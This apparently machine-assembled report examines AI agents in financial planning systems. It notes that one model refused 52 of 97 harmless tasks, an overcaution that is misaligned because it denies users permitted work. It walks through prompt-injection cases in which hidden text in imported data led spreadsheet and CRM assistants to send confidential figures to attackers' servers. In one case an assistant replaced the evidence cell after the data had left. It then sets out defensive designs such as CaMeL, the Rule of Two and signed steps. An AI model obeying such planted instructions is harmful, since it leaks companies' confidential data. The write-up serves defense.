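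Researchers have tested agents that change records in real business software, but these tests used ERP systems rather than planning systems. *Anchor* (2026) includes 300 tasks in Odoo, a widely used ERP system, covering customer orders, inventory and manufacturing. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), a coding agent runs business processes in a live ERP system. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) covers ERPNext, another ERP system.

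There is therefore no public figure for how often an agent chooses "add" instead of "replace", loads actual results into the budget, repeats a load after a timeout, or starts a consolidation before the data has arrived. Vendors may have measured this privately. The Odoo test shows that a public test of these errors is practical, because each task runs on a fresh copy of the database and can't damage a company's real records.

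A planning test would need to compare the whole cube before and after each run. If it checked only consolidated revenue, an agent could overwrite next year's budget and still pass.

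## How can outside data turn an agent against its user?

To forecast revenue and costs, a company needs information from outside its own records, such as how fast the market will grow and what suppliers will charge. Agents now collect and use some of this information themselves. SAP's *Financial Planning Assistant* describes one agent that forecasts from company and external data and another that assesses market signals. The assistant that coordinates them can also update the plan. Workday suggests using outside market data to explain why results differ from the budget.

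Outside data is written by people who don't work for the company, and they may have included text meant for the agent. *AI in Excel and Google Sheets*, a guide by the security firm PromptArmor, lists common entry points for such text, including benchmarks copied from the web, suppliers' templates and emails that software turns into spreadsheet rows. It also lists exports from a company's own sales, support and personnel systems, which look like internal data but may contain text typed by a customer or job applicant.

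### Instructions and data in one stream

Suppose a planner asks an agent to compare her company's growth with an industry benchmark. The model receives the developer's instructions, the planner's question, the benchmark file and the figures from the cube as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. Markers can show which part came from the user, and developers train models to give that part more weight. But the markers are only more input, and the model may still act on a sentence in the benchmark file as if the planner had written it.

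The planner may not see that sentence. An attacker can write it in white letters on a white background, in a tiny font or in an unused column, and the agent still reads the cell.

The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a similar attack in which someone types commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no equally dependable way to separate the two. An agent also can't ignore every instruction in a file, because some are legitimate. A supplier's template might ask for prices in euros without tax, and the planner would want the agent to comply.

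### Three conditions for theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. A connection to the planning system provides the first. A web search tool can provide the other two, because it brings in strangers' text and sends requests to outside servers.

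MCP makes this combination easy to create by accident. A company might connect its planning system, email and a web search tool to one assistant. Each vendor may have secured its own product, but none controls what the other tools can do. Willison argues that vendors can't protect users who combine tools this way.

An agent can leak private data just by choosing which links to follow. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* includes a July 2026 case in which Ayush Paul got personal facts out of Claude's chat product. Anthropic had stopped Claude from composing its own web addresses, so it couldn't put private information in one. But Claude could still follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter, and the order in which Claude followed the links spelled out the user's name. He also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic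 has since stopped the tool from following such links. Leaking a three-digit revenue figure this way would have taken three steps, with ten links to choose from at each.

### Demonstrations on spreadsheets

PromptArmor, a firm that sells monitoring of AI products, has demonstrated data theft through three AI spreadsheet assistants. In each case, a user with a confidential financial model imported an outside dataset that contained hidden instructions. When the user asked for ordinary help with the data, the assistant took an action that sent the confidential figures to the attacker's server. The demonstrations involved spreadsheets rather than planning systems, and they don't show how often such attacks would work.

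PromptArmor's *CellShock* describes an attack on a test version of Claude for Excel in November 2025. Hidden text in outside data advertised a fake tool for turning spreadsheet data into pictures. When the user asked for a chart, Claude inserted a formula that loaded an image from the attacker's server and included a summary of the financial model in the image's address. When Excel requested the image, the attacker's server recorded revenue projections, cash flow growth and operating margins.

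The user had approved this edit, but the approval request mentioned only adding a visualization and didn't show the formula. Excel can warn about outside connections, but it gave no warning here because the user had created the workbook on their own computer. In some runs, Claude checked the cell before the image had loaded, treated it as an error and replaced it with a normal chart, which hid the evidence after the data had already been sent.

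Anthropic added a warning for content that contacts outside servers. When PromptArmor retested the product on 24 November, the warning didn't always appear, and it didn't display invisible characters that could carry stolen data. The new default model, Claude Opus 4.5, resisted the attack much better, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, which remained available to users, still followed the hidden text. PromptArmor later described a red warning that shows the full formula.

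That account is in PromptArmor's *Ramp’s Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials*, which reports almost the same attack on a spreadsheet product from Ramp, the finance software company that helped build APEX-Accounting. Ramp's assistant inserted the formula without asking the user for approval. PromptArmor reported the problem on 19 February 2026 and followed up twice before Ramp acknowledged the report on 14 March. Ramp fixed the problem on 16 March.

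The most damaging demonstration is in PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*, published on 27 May 2026. The planted text led ChatGPT to run the attacker's script with the permissions the user had given the extension. The script copied the financial model, followed a link in it to a budgeting workbook, and continued copying workbooks and following links until it had taken 12 workbooks. It could also edit workbooks and cover the ChatGPT sidebar with an imitation that asked for the user's password.

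The attack worked even if the user had turned off automatic edits, and pressing "stop" didn't halt a script that was already running. One critic objected that the user in the demonstration had told ChatGPT to follow a workflow in the imported sheet, so the user was the one misled. But finance staff often receive templates with instructions, and it's normal to ask an assistant to follow them.

PromptArmor told OpenAI about the flaw on 8 May and said it had received only an automated reply by the time it published its report. The report doesn't mention a fix, so a company that uses the extension should ask OpenAI whether the flaw remains.

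### What planted text could do in a planning system

In a connected planning system, planted text could do serious harm even if the agent's tools were read-only. Suppose the planner's assistant can read the cube and open web pages, and the benchmark file contains a hidden request for unpublished plans. The agent lists the scenarios and finds one for a possible acquisition. It exports the figures and sends them to the attacker's server in a web request. Every call to the planning system is a permitted read under the planner's login, so the system allows it.

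The attacker might also find more data in a planning system than in a spreadsheet. PromptArmor's script could take only the workbooks it found by following links, but an agent can search a cube by scenario, company and account. The planner's login still limits what the agent can reach, but if the agent uses a shared administrator account, the whole group's data could be exposed.

An attacker who cannot send data out can still influence the agent's answer. ShiftMag's *AI agents aren’t safe from prompt injection, and spreadsheets prove it* builds an attack around a routine purchasing task, in which an agent compares price files from three invented cloud hosting companies and picks the cheapest. A dishonest supplier could try to win the contract by influencing that choice.

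If the agent can also load data or run rules, an attacker can change figures as well as steal them. Changing figures requires only that the agent reads untrusted content and can take a write action, so blocking its web access would make theft harder but wouldn't protect the figures. For example, planted text could cause the agent to run an allocation rule a second time through an ordinary rule request, which would double the allocated costs if the rule adds to existing values.

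A rule tool can let the attacker change cells that the user isn't allowed to edit, because some rules run with more access than the person who starts them. The attacker doesn't need to know the names of the company's rules if the agent can look them up.

The attacker may also be a colleague. A department head whose bonus depends on beating the budget could hide text in the file the department submits to head office. The head office planner's agent, which has access to every department's budget, would then read that text.

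Planted text can also stay in a company's systems until a user's agent reads it. In September 2025, researchers at Noma Security demonstrated this on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. They put instructions in a public web form for sales enquiries, and Salesforce stored the enquiry as a normal record. When an employee asked the agent about it, the agent sent email addresses from the company's sales records to a server the researchers controlled. Willison reports that Salesforce fixed the problem by restricting the web addresses its agent can link to.

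This case is closer to a planning system than the spreadsheet demonstrations, because the text came from a shared business record. A planning system that imports comments or product descriptions along with the figures could store planted text in the same way, and an agent using a login that has more permissions might read it weeks later.

### How often do the attacks work?

Attack success rates depend heavily on the model, the kind of task and the number of attempts. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results on 1,804 attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan, which selected attacks that had worked on several models. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the chance was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between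 24% and 53% against most of the others.

For tasks where the model calls tools, as in an MCP connection, the rate for Fable 5.1 was 0.0% even with 15 attempts. That is encouraging, but the test used only existing attacks. Anthropic warns that a model can resist familiar attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones, so it also reports tests with attacks that people or software had refined against earlier Claude models. The table shows how many scenarios had at least one successful attack on Fable 5.1. The extra safeguards check for prompt injection in what the agent reads, and in the browsing test they also check its actions.

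| Task | Attempts per scenario | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The coding results look alarming partly because the software attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios and could try 200 times in each without anyone noticing. Individual attempts by the stronger attacker succeeded 57% of the time without the safeguards and 13% with them.

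Before the safeguards were added, all of that attacker's successes were against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system passes a request to Opus 4.8 when a filter flags it as possible hacking, which happened to about 64% of the requests in the test. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The switch is less common outside coding, at under 10% in the Gray Swan tasks with tools. A finance team that chooses a model for its resistance to prompt injection should still check whether another model may sometimes replace it.

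Figures that VentureBeat reported for the older Claude Opus 4.6 show why the number of attempts matters. When that model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, ten would have been enough to reach

1 − 0.822¹⁰ ≈ 0.86.

The measured rate was lower than this even after 200 attempts, so some situations must have been much harder to attack than others. A company can't assume an average rate applies to its own set-up.

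A supplier that sends a price file every week could attempt an attack 15 times in less than four months. An attacker could also plant one piece of text in a benchmark that 5,000 finance teams download. At a success rate of 0.1%, the attack would work on about five teams. The actual number could be zero or far higher, because teams that use the same model would probably get similar results. Willison considers a product that stops 95% of attacks inadequate because an attacker can keep trying until something works.

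TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers typed instructions into the chat, but failed more often when the instructions came through tools and outside content. An agent that reads supplier files faces the second kind of attack. OpenAI says its later model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has also replaced Fable 5.1 with a model announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the rates in the table predate its new model.

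### False figures

An agent that ignored every planted instruction could still use a false number. Suppose the group expects revenue of 1,200 this year, and its market is growing by 3% a year. A benchmark puts the growth at 8%, and an agent uses that rate for a three-year forecast. Revenue in the third year comes out at

1,200 × 1.08³ ≈ 1,512,

instead of 1,200 × 1.03³ ≈ 1,311. The forecast is about 200 too high, and the company may hire staff or borrow money to prepare for sales that never come. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would find nothing wrong, because the file contains only a growth rate.

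Whoever published the 8% figure may have made an honest mistake, or may profit from it. A supplier that publishes a price index could exaggerate future increases to make its own offer look cheap. Market sentiment may be easier to manipulate than a benchmark, because anyone can publish a false story about falling demand. If ten websites copy the story, an agent may treat them as ten independent sources.

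Human analysts also use bad figures, but someone who types 8% into a forecast can usually tell a colleague where it came from. One SAP agent can assess the market, another can produce the forecast, and the assistant can update the plan. A planner who sees only the result may not know that it depends on one outside number. SAP says the assistant will be accurate and auditable because it runs on "governed SAP data, models, and controls". These should help people trace how the assistant calculated a forecast, but they can't show that an outside growth rate is true. Models can also accept false information from inside the company, as they did with the planted records in the Era test.

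### Searches that reveal a plan

An agent can also reveal a secret through its own searches, even without an attacker. In Microsoft's example, Copilot's queries contained the name of an acquisition target but didn't mention the acquisition. A longer task could reveal much more. Suppose a planner asks how buying the target would affect the group's debt in 2027. The agent might search for the target's loans, then for what happens to those loans if the company is sold, and then for the merger rules in both companies' countries. Each search is reasonable, but someone who saw all of them could infer that a takeover was being considered.

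The search provider receives all of these queries. The websites the agent opens also receive requests, and one of those sites may belong to the target. Claude's requests show that they come from Claude, so the target might notice an AI assistant reading its loan documents, although the requests wouldn't normally name the buyer.

Leaving out the target's name may not be enough to hide its identity. A search for the only listed maker of a certain ferry engine identifies the company just as well. A planned factory closure can leak the same way. To estimate the cost, an agent may search for redundancy rules along with the factory's town and number of employees, which could identify the factory if the town is small.

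## Which controls are needed once outside data enters the workflow?

The most important control is to design the workflow so that no single agent session combines text from outsiders, access to confidential figures, and the power to write or send. A session is everything the model works with between one fresh start and the next. Planted text can influence any later step in the same session, but it can't reach a new session unless someone or something carries it over.

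Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. Within a session, an agent may have at most two of three properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta says the agent shouldn't work without a person or another reliable check validating what it does. Property C includes changes as well as messages, so the rule also covers an attacker who wants to corrupt a budget rather than steal it.

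A planning agent that can access company data and make changes can load a ledger file and run rules, but it may not open outside data such as a supplier's price list. An agent that can read outside data and communicate externally can research the web, but it has no access to the company's figures. An agent that can read both outside data and company data can compare a benchmark with the planning cube, but it can't change anything or contact anyone. This also rules out live web searches, because they send data out.

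The rule makes agents less convenient to use. A planner can no longer compare her company's growth with the industry's using one assistant that searches the web and reads the cube. Meta allows a one-way switch, in which the agent starts on the web and loses its ability to communicate once it opens internal systems. But the web text is still in its context, so the agent must not write to the cube either. The rule is also hard to apply to a forecast that runs overnight, when nobody is there to approve anything. During the day, people may approve requests without reading them.

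OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users towards less governed tools. If the company blocks a search, a planner might paste the figures into a personal chatbot instead, which would be worse than allowing the search.

### A forecast that uses market data

A forecast based on market data needs all three properties somewhere, because it reads outside documents, uses the company's revenue and writes a result. The company can divide them among separate programs. Suppose the finance team updates its three-year forecast every quarter with a growth rate from an industry report:

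1. **A person defines the request.** Someone in finance writes a standing request for the growth rate of one market and lists the publishers to use. The planning agent doesn't write this request, because one based on the cube could reveal what the company is planning.
2. **A reader extracts the figures.** The reader is a model that receives the report but has no access to the cube, email or any other tool. It must answer in three fixed fields: a market code, a year and a growth rate. There is no field for comments.
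3. **Ordinary code checks the fields.** It confirms that the market code is on a list, the year is the one requested, and the rate is a number between, say, −10% and 15%. It takes the publisher and date from the download itself, since planted text could make the reader report false ones.
4. **The code saves accepted figures in a separate store,** together with a link to the report. It sends rejected figures to a person.
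5. **The planning agent reads the store.** It sees a market code, a year and a rate such as 3%, but no free text. It calculates the forecast in a draft scenario, and a person reviews the draft before it replaces anything.

Hidden text in the report can still mislead the agent that reads it. But that agent can only fill in three fields, and an instruction to email the acquisition scenario doesn't fit in any of them.

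The fields can't guarantee that the figure is true. *APPA* (2026), which describes a system for controlling how data moves between agents, warns that a compromised reader "can still select an allowed false value". The false growth rate of 8% from the earlier example is within the permitted range. The code could also compare each rate with last quarter's and send any change of more than two percentage points to a person. That would catch a jump from 3% to 8%, but a publisher that started at 3% and added 1.5 points each quarter would reach 7.5% after three quarters without triggering the check. Comparing the rate with a second publisher's is a better check, as long as the two don't copy each other.

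The design also loses information an analyst would want, such as an explanation in the report that growth was high only because of a one-off event. The reader can write a summary for a person, but the team has to keep that summary away from the planning agent and out of the cube's comments.

Other designs make a similar trade-off. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper in which researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere propose patterns that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

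### Tracking where a value came from

Fixed fields work well for growth rates, but some tasks need a name or address from outside. Suppose a planner asks an agent to send the company's order forecast to the contact named in a supplier's file. A reader model without tools extracts the email address, and a second model, which never sees the file, sends the forecast. An attacker who can edit the file can still steal the forecast by replacing the address with their own.

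CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design, which builds on his own 2023 proposal for separating the two models. In the supplier example it would work like this:

1. A privileged model reads only the planner's request and writes a short program that opens the file, extracts the address and sends the forecast.
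2. A quarantined model without tools reads the file and returns the address. The privileged model never sees it.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program, tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it. Anything derived from a tagged value inherits the tag.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policies. The address came from the supplier's file, so the interpreter asks the planner before sending, unless the address is on a list of trusted contacts.

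The policies can protect both secrets and actions. *Flowsh* (2026) gives the basic rule for secrets: data may leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. For actions, *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment tool that rejects any recipient or amount from an untrusted source. A planning system could similarly reject a rule name, scenario or load mode that came from an outside file.

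FIDES, a system from Microsoft, labels the model's whole context as well as individual values. According to *SPA* (2026), the context label combines the labels of everything the planning model has seen, and FIDES checks each later tool call against it. An agent that has read a supplier's file may therefore be unable to run a consolidation rule in the same session.

CaMeLoT adds a check before the program starts. It analyses every path through the program and rejects the program if any path breaks a policy, such as by taking an action before the required approval. It then shows the model that path so it can repair the program. At month-end, this would be better than discovering the problem halfway through, after some of the figures had changed. The check may also reject safe programs, because it considers paths through loops that could never occur.

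None of this fully prevents an outside value from influencing which tool runs. Suppose the program runs an expansion budget rule if market growth exceeds 5% and the standard rule otherwise. A false rate of 8% would trigger the expansion rule. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. The attacker can't add an action to the program but can choose between the actions already there, so someone should review the conditions as well as the list of tools.

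CaMeL can also improve privacy. Willison points out that the privileged model's provider receives only the user's request, while a smaller model on the company's own machines can process the data. An AI provider would then hold fewer copies of unpublished results.

### How many tasks does tracking cost?

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, "while maintaining comparable task performance". Newer measurements show a larger drop in performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models on 112 tasks about industrial equipment, in which a coordinating agent delegated work to specialised agents. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

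The researchers didn't enable any policies on where data could go. A company that did would probably see more tasks fail, because the interpreter would block some legitimate calls.

Most failures happened because the model had to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds an unexpected problem, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths it wrote in advance. In several runs, a specialised agent couldn't find data for the requested period or machine and returned similar data instead, and the program could continue without detecting the substitution. Protection against attackers can therefore make ordinary mistakes harder to catch. In a planning system, for example, February's costs could end up in March's forecast.

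CaMeL also has a weakness when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. Planted text in the applicant database entered the summary, and the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated those instructions as trusted and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

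A fix called multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In tests with 949 attacks on each model, an average of 12.9% succeeded without protection, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The fix reduced task completion by another 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. SAP's planning assistant also coordinates several agents, so a customer should ask whether information about a value's source is kept each time one agent passes the value to another.

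Other successors try to recover some of the lost work. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports completing about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies enforced, but on only 21 user tasks. When *APPA* blocks a step, it looks for a permitted way to continue. It retained 64.2% to 91% utility, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

Tracking also becomes more restrictive as labels spread. If an outside growth rate makes a forecast untrusted, the group total inherits the label, and so does any report that uses the total. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this "label creep" for sensitive data in tasks with 20 tool calls. When four of the calls introduced sensitive data, the share of calls under restriction was about five percentage points higher with a central coordinator than with direct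 connections between agents. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents helped, but no arrangement stopped the spread.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that these systems need a safe way to remove labels. In the market forecast, the label comes off when the code and a person accept the growth rate. If they accept a false rate, the system will treat it as trusted from then on.

### Signing the steps in advance

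A quarterly report follows roughly the same steps each time, so a company can authorise them before the agent starts. Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026) designed a system for this in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* and used a financial report as an example. One agent coordinates the work, while another retrieves ledger, payroll and tax records and drafts the report. In their attack scenario, text planted in the tax database enters the draft, passes human review, and then makes the coordinating agent email company data to an outsider.

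The system prevents the email as follows:

1. An employee prepares a list of steps. Each names a tool and the arguments it may receive, such as submitting the approved report to recipients A and B.
2. Software adds to each step a hash of the next one. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. The employee signs the first fingerprint and the number of steps with a private key.
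3. During the run, a controller verifies the signature and releases one step at a time, after checking that its fingerprint matches.
4. The agent proposes a tool call, and the controller carries it out only if the tool and arguments fit the released step.

Each fingerprint covers the next, so one signature protects the whole list. Nobody can change, remove or reorder a step without breaking the chain. The planted text may still lead the agent to propose the email, but no signed step permits it.

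When the controller compares arguments, it requires web addresses to be identical but can ignore the order of a list. For records such as invoice lines, it also counts duplicates, so a list that contains a line twice doesn't match one that contains it once. This would be useful for load files, where a duplicated row can double a figure.

Weng and colleagues tested the system on several sets of tasks:

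| Measure | Model | Without the system | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | DeepSeek-Chat | 69.4% | 0% |
| Tasks completed with no attack, AgentDojo | DeepSeek-Chat | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Attacker changed a payment's details | GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% |
| Attacker changed a payment's details | DeepSeek-Chat | 51.8% | 0% |
| Attack followed, office tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
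| Office tasks fully completed with no attack | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

The system's protection doesn't depend on the model's ability to resist attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to a small model, Llama3-8B, the success rate rose from 3% to 84% without the system. With the system, it stayed at zero, although the model still tried to use the attacker's tool in 76% of cases.

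With the system in place, 8.3% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini in the AgentDojo benchmark still succeeded. In every successful attack, the attacker only wanted the agent to mention a particular hotel, which the system didn't prevent because it controls the agent's actions and not its text. In the financial example, it would block the email to the outsider but still let the agent send a manipulated report to A and B.

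Signed steps also suit only predictable work. Nobody can list in advance every tool call an agent will need to explain a fall in revenue, and Weng and colleagues exclude such open-ended tasks. If an employee signs a load step that accepts any scenario, the agent can still choose the wrong one. A failed check stops the remaining steps but doesn't reverse the finished ones, which could leave a month-end close half done. The prototype also doesn't link signatures to employees' roles, so the company must check separately that the signer was allowed to authorise the work.

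### What may leave, and where it may go

A company also needs to limit where its agents can send data, and it should enforce the limit outside the model. OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense" and recommends network controls that keep sensitive data from reaching unapproved destinations.

**Permitted destinations.** In the market forecast, the program that downloads reports needs to reach only the chosen publishers, and the planning agent needs to reach only the planning system, the store of checked figures and its AI provider. Meta also suggests blocking web addresses that the agent composes itself. That would stop an agent from putting revenue figures in an address, but it wouldn't have stopped the attack in which Claude spelled out a user's name by following existing links in a certain order. A list of permitted sites would stop both, unless it included a file-sharing service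 where the attacker also had an account.

The software that displays an agent's answers shouldn't load outside images automatically. PromptArmor lists several spreadsheet functions that can also send data out, including WEBSERVICE in Excel and IMPORTDATA and IMPORTXML in Google Sheets. HYPERLINK can do so when the user clicks the link. A company can reject any agent edit that contains these functions, or require an approval screen that shows the whole formula and where it would send data.

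A filter can remove project names, acquisition targets and unpublished figures from an agent's search queries. It will miss a description that identifies a company without naming it, so it is safer to do the research in a separate session that has never contained the plan. The user's question can still reveal the plan, so Meta recommends telling users how an agent might share their data. For a secret acquisition, the company could buy data on the whole industry and search it on its own machines, so that the supplier can't see which business it is considering.

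Agents should use only connectors that the company has approved. OpenAI advises companies to keep an inventory that records each connector's owner, its expected effect and the agents that may use it. An update can add a write action to a connector that was read-only when the company approved it, so new actions should stay blocked until someone reviews them. Companies should also test connectors in combination.

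The guidance for MCP deals mainly with securing the connection, but an agent with a secure connection can still obey instructions planted in the data it reads. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* covers risks such as hijacked sessions and compromised servers on a user's computer, and advises giving each connection as little access as possible. Bastion's *MCP Security Best Practices* notes that the MCP specification forbids token passthrough, in which a server accepts a login token issued for another service and forwards it. Without that rule, a token stolen from a less sensitive service might open the planning system.

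OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, also covers the agent's behaviour. Its list of ten risks for agentic applications dates from 9 December 2025, according to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the first four as hijacked goals, misuse of legitimate tools, abuse of identities and privileges, and compromised tools or components.

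The security firm Aikido highlights OWASP's principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy its task requires. This goes further than limiting access. An agent may need the data load tool every month, but it doesn't have to decide when to load or which file to use. Fidelis Security recommends that a person confirm any mid-task change to an agent's goal or plan.

### What filters and model training add

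Filters check what an agent reads for planted instructions, and training makes a model less likely to follow them. Both leave the agent free to change its plan, so they avoid many of CaMeL's drawbacks. They may work well with a strong model. In the multi-agent tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, and only 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. A simple measure may do little to protect a weaker model. When Weng and colleagues marked outside text so that DeepSeek-Chat could recognise it, the attack success rate fell only from 69.4% to 63.9%.

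Training can also make a model too cautious. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the multi-agent test, perhaps because it detected signs of a security test.

Tests with a fixed set of attacks overstate how well a defence works against attackers who adapt. Filters and training are still worth having because they reduce the number of attacks that reach the other controls. But to prevent an outcome it can't accept, such as the early release of its results, a company needs a control that works even when the model has been fooled.

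### Minimum controls for four workflows

In the table, a cube that imports customers' comments counts as outside data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends keeping permissions narrow and adding tracking.

| Workflow | Example | Minimum controls |
|---|---|---|
| Internal data, read-only | Explain why March costs exceeded the budget | Personal login with read-only tools; approved connectors only; no web search, email or automatic loading of outside images |
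| Internal data with writes | Load B's ledger file and consolidate the group | Personal or dedicated login with only the write tools the task needs; no outside text in the session; a fixed order of steps; approval and reconciliation of changes |
| Outside data, read-only | Compare the company's growth with an industry benchmark | Separate reader without access to the cube; fixed fields that code checks; a list of permitted destinations; research questions that don't reveal plans |
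| Outside data with writes | Update the forecast with a new market growth rate | All the controls for outside data, plus narrow write tools, approval and reconciliation; a block on outside values choosing a rule, scenario, load mode or recipient; a reviewer who sees each outside figure with its source and date |

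## Which checks catch a wrong change before and after it is made?

Some checks stop a wrong change before it reaches the figures that other people use, and others find it afterwards. A data load needs both kinds. In the earlier example, an agent has to load company B's March file, which contains outside sales of 40 and sales to company A of 5. A's revenue of 60 is already in the cube, so the group should report 100. A finance team could put the load through these steps:

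1. **The agent proposes the load.** It names the file, company, month, scenario and load mode, but it has no tool that writes to the actual results.
2. **Code validates the proposal.** It accepts only March, the actuals scenario and replace mode, and checks that March is still open.
3. **The load runs in a draft scenario,** a working copy that nobody else's reports use.
4. **The system shows the difference** between the draft and the current figures.
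5. **A person approves or rejects the difference.**
6. **The system commits the change once,** under a unique request number.
7. **Code compares totals** in the cube with totals from B's ledger.
8. **An administrator locks March.**

The code that validates the proposal has to get the correct month and scenario from a source other than the agent, such as the team's month-end calendar. Otherwise, if the agent mistakes April for March, the code will check the proposal against the same wrong month and find no error. Locking comes last because a lock would also protect any wrong figures in the cube. Once the entities are locked, a delayed repeat of the load does no harm in Oracle's consolidation product, which skips locked entities.

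### How a draft scenario works

Essbase, Oracle's cube database, has built-in drafts. Oracle calls each draft a scenario, meaning a separate working copy rather than a label such as Budget. According to Oracle's *Scenario Workflow*, the draft's owner and invited colleagues change its figures, and the owner then submits it for approval. Nobody can write to the draft after that. If every approver accepts it, the owner applies it, and its figures overwrite those in the cube.

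If nobody names an approver, the owner can apply the draft without approval. Database managers can also merge a draft into the cube with a calculation script, even if they aren't approvers, so an agent with a database manager's login could merge its own draft.

Calculations can also bypass the draft. Oracle's *Enable Scenario Modeling* explains that existing scripts and rules keep running on the real figures unless someone starts them from an Excel sheet opened through the draft. An agent that runs a rule through an API has no such sheet open, so it could change the real figures while the team thinks the agent is working on the draft. A company should use a copy of the cube to test whether its agent's loads and rules write to the draft or to the real figures.

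Applying a draft overwrites figures instead of adding to them, so applying B's draft twice still leaves 45. But Oracle lets people reapply an old draft. If an accountant has corrected B's outside sales to 41 in the meantime, reapplying the draft changes them back to 40.

A company that uses IBM's planning product and wants a person to approve changes should not connect the agent to the tool that publishes sandboxes.

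### Why the control total fails when the accounts balance

In the earlier double load, a timeout led the agent to load B's file twice, which left B's revenue at 90 although the accounts balanced. A control total is a sum that someone computes independently of the load and compares with the result. B's ledger shows March revenue of 45, so the comparison gives a difference of

90 − 45 = 45.

The check fails by exactly the amount in the file, which suggests a duplicate.

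The rows of a complete file add up to zero however many times the agent loads it, because debits and credits cancel out, so it is better to compare revenue, costs and other groups of accounts separately, in B's own currency. The 45 has to come from the ledger, because a total taken from the load file would miss any rows the export left out.

Software should read the other figure directly from March's actual results instead of taking it from the agent, because every model in the Era tests produced at least one false claim.

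If the double load is in a draft, the comparison finds it before anyone approves the change. If the agent writes straight to the cube, the comparison can only find the error after the data is loaded, so it should run before consolidation starts.

### A request number that survives a retry

A unique request number, which programmers call an idempotency key, would have prevented the second load:

1. Before the first attempt, ordinary code creates a number for this change, say 0317, and stores it.
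2. The connector sends the load with the number 0317. The planning system records the number and starts the job.
3. The reply gets lost, and the connector sends the load again with the same number.
4. The planning system finds 0317 in its records and returns the status of the first job instead of starting another.

B's revenue stays at 45. Every attempt at the same change must use the same number, so the model must not be able to make up a new one when it retries.

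The planning system has to support these numbers, and no standard for them is finished. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes a way to send one with a web request, but it was still a draft in October 2026. When the developer MarlzRana (2026) sketched a similar field for MCP tool calls, another contributor replied that MCP's software couldn't add fields before the specification did.

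*Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) explains that an MCP server can label a tool as idempotent. The label describes how the tool is supposed to behave, but it doesn't make a repeated call safe.

Asking for approval can cause an operation to run twice. In the July 2026 version of MCP, a tool can pause to ask the user for confirmation, and the assistant then sends the original call again. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* points out that this is a retry, and quotes US National Security Agency guidance that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". If the server started the load before pausing, the second call could load the data again.

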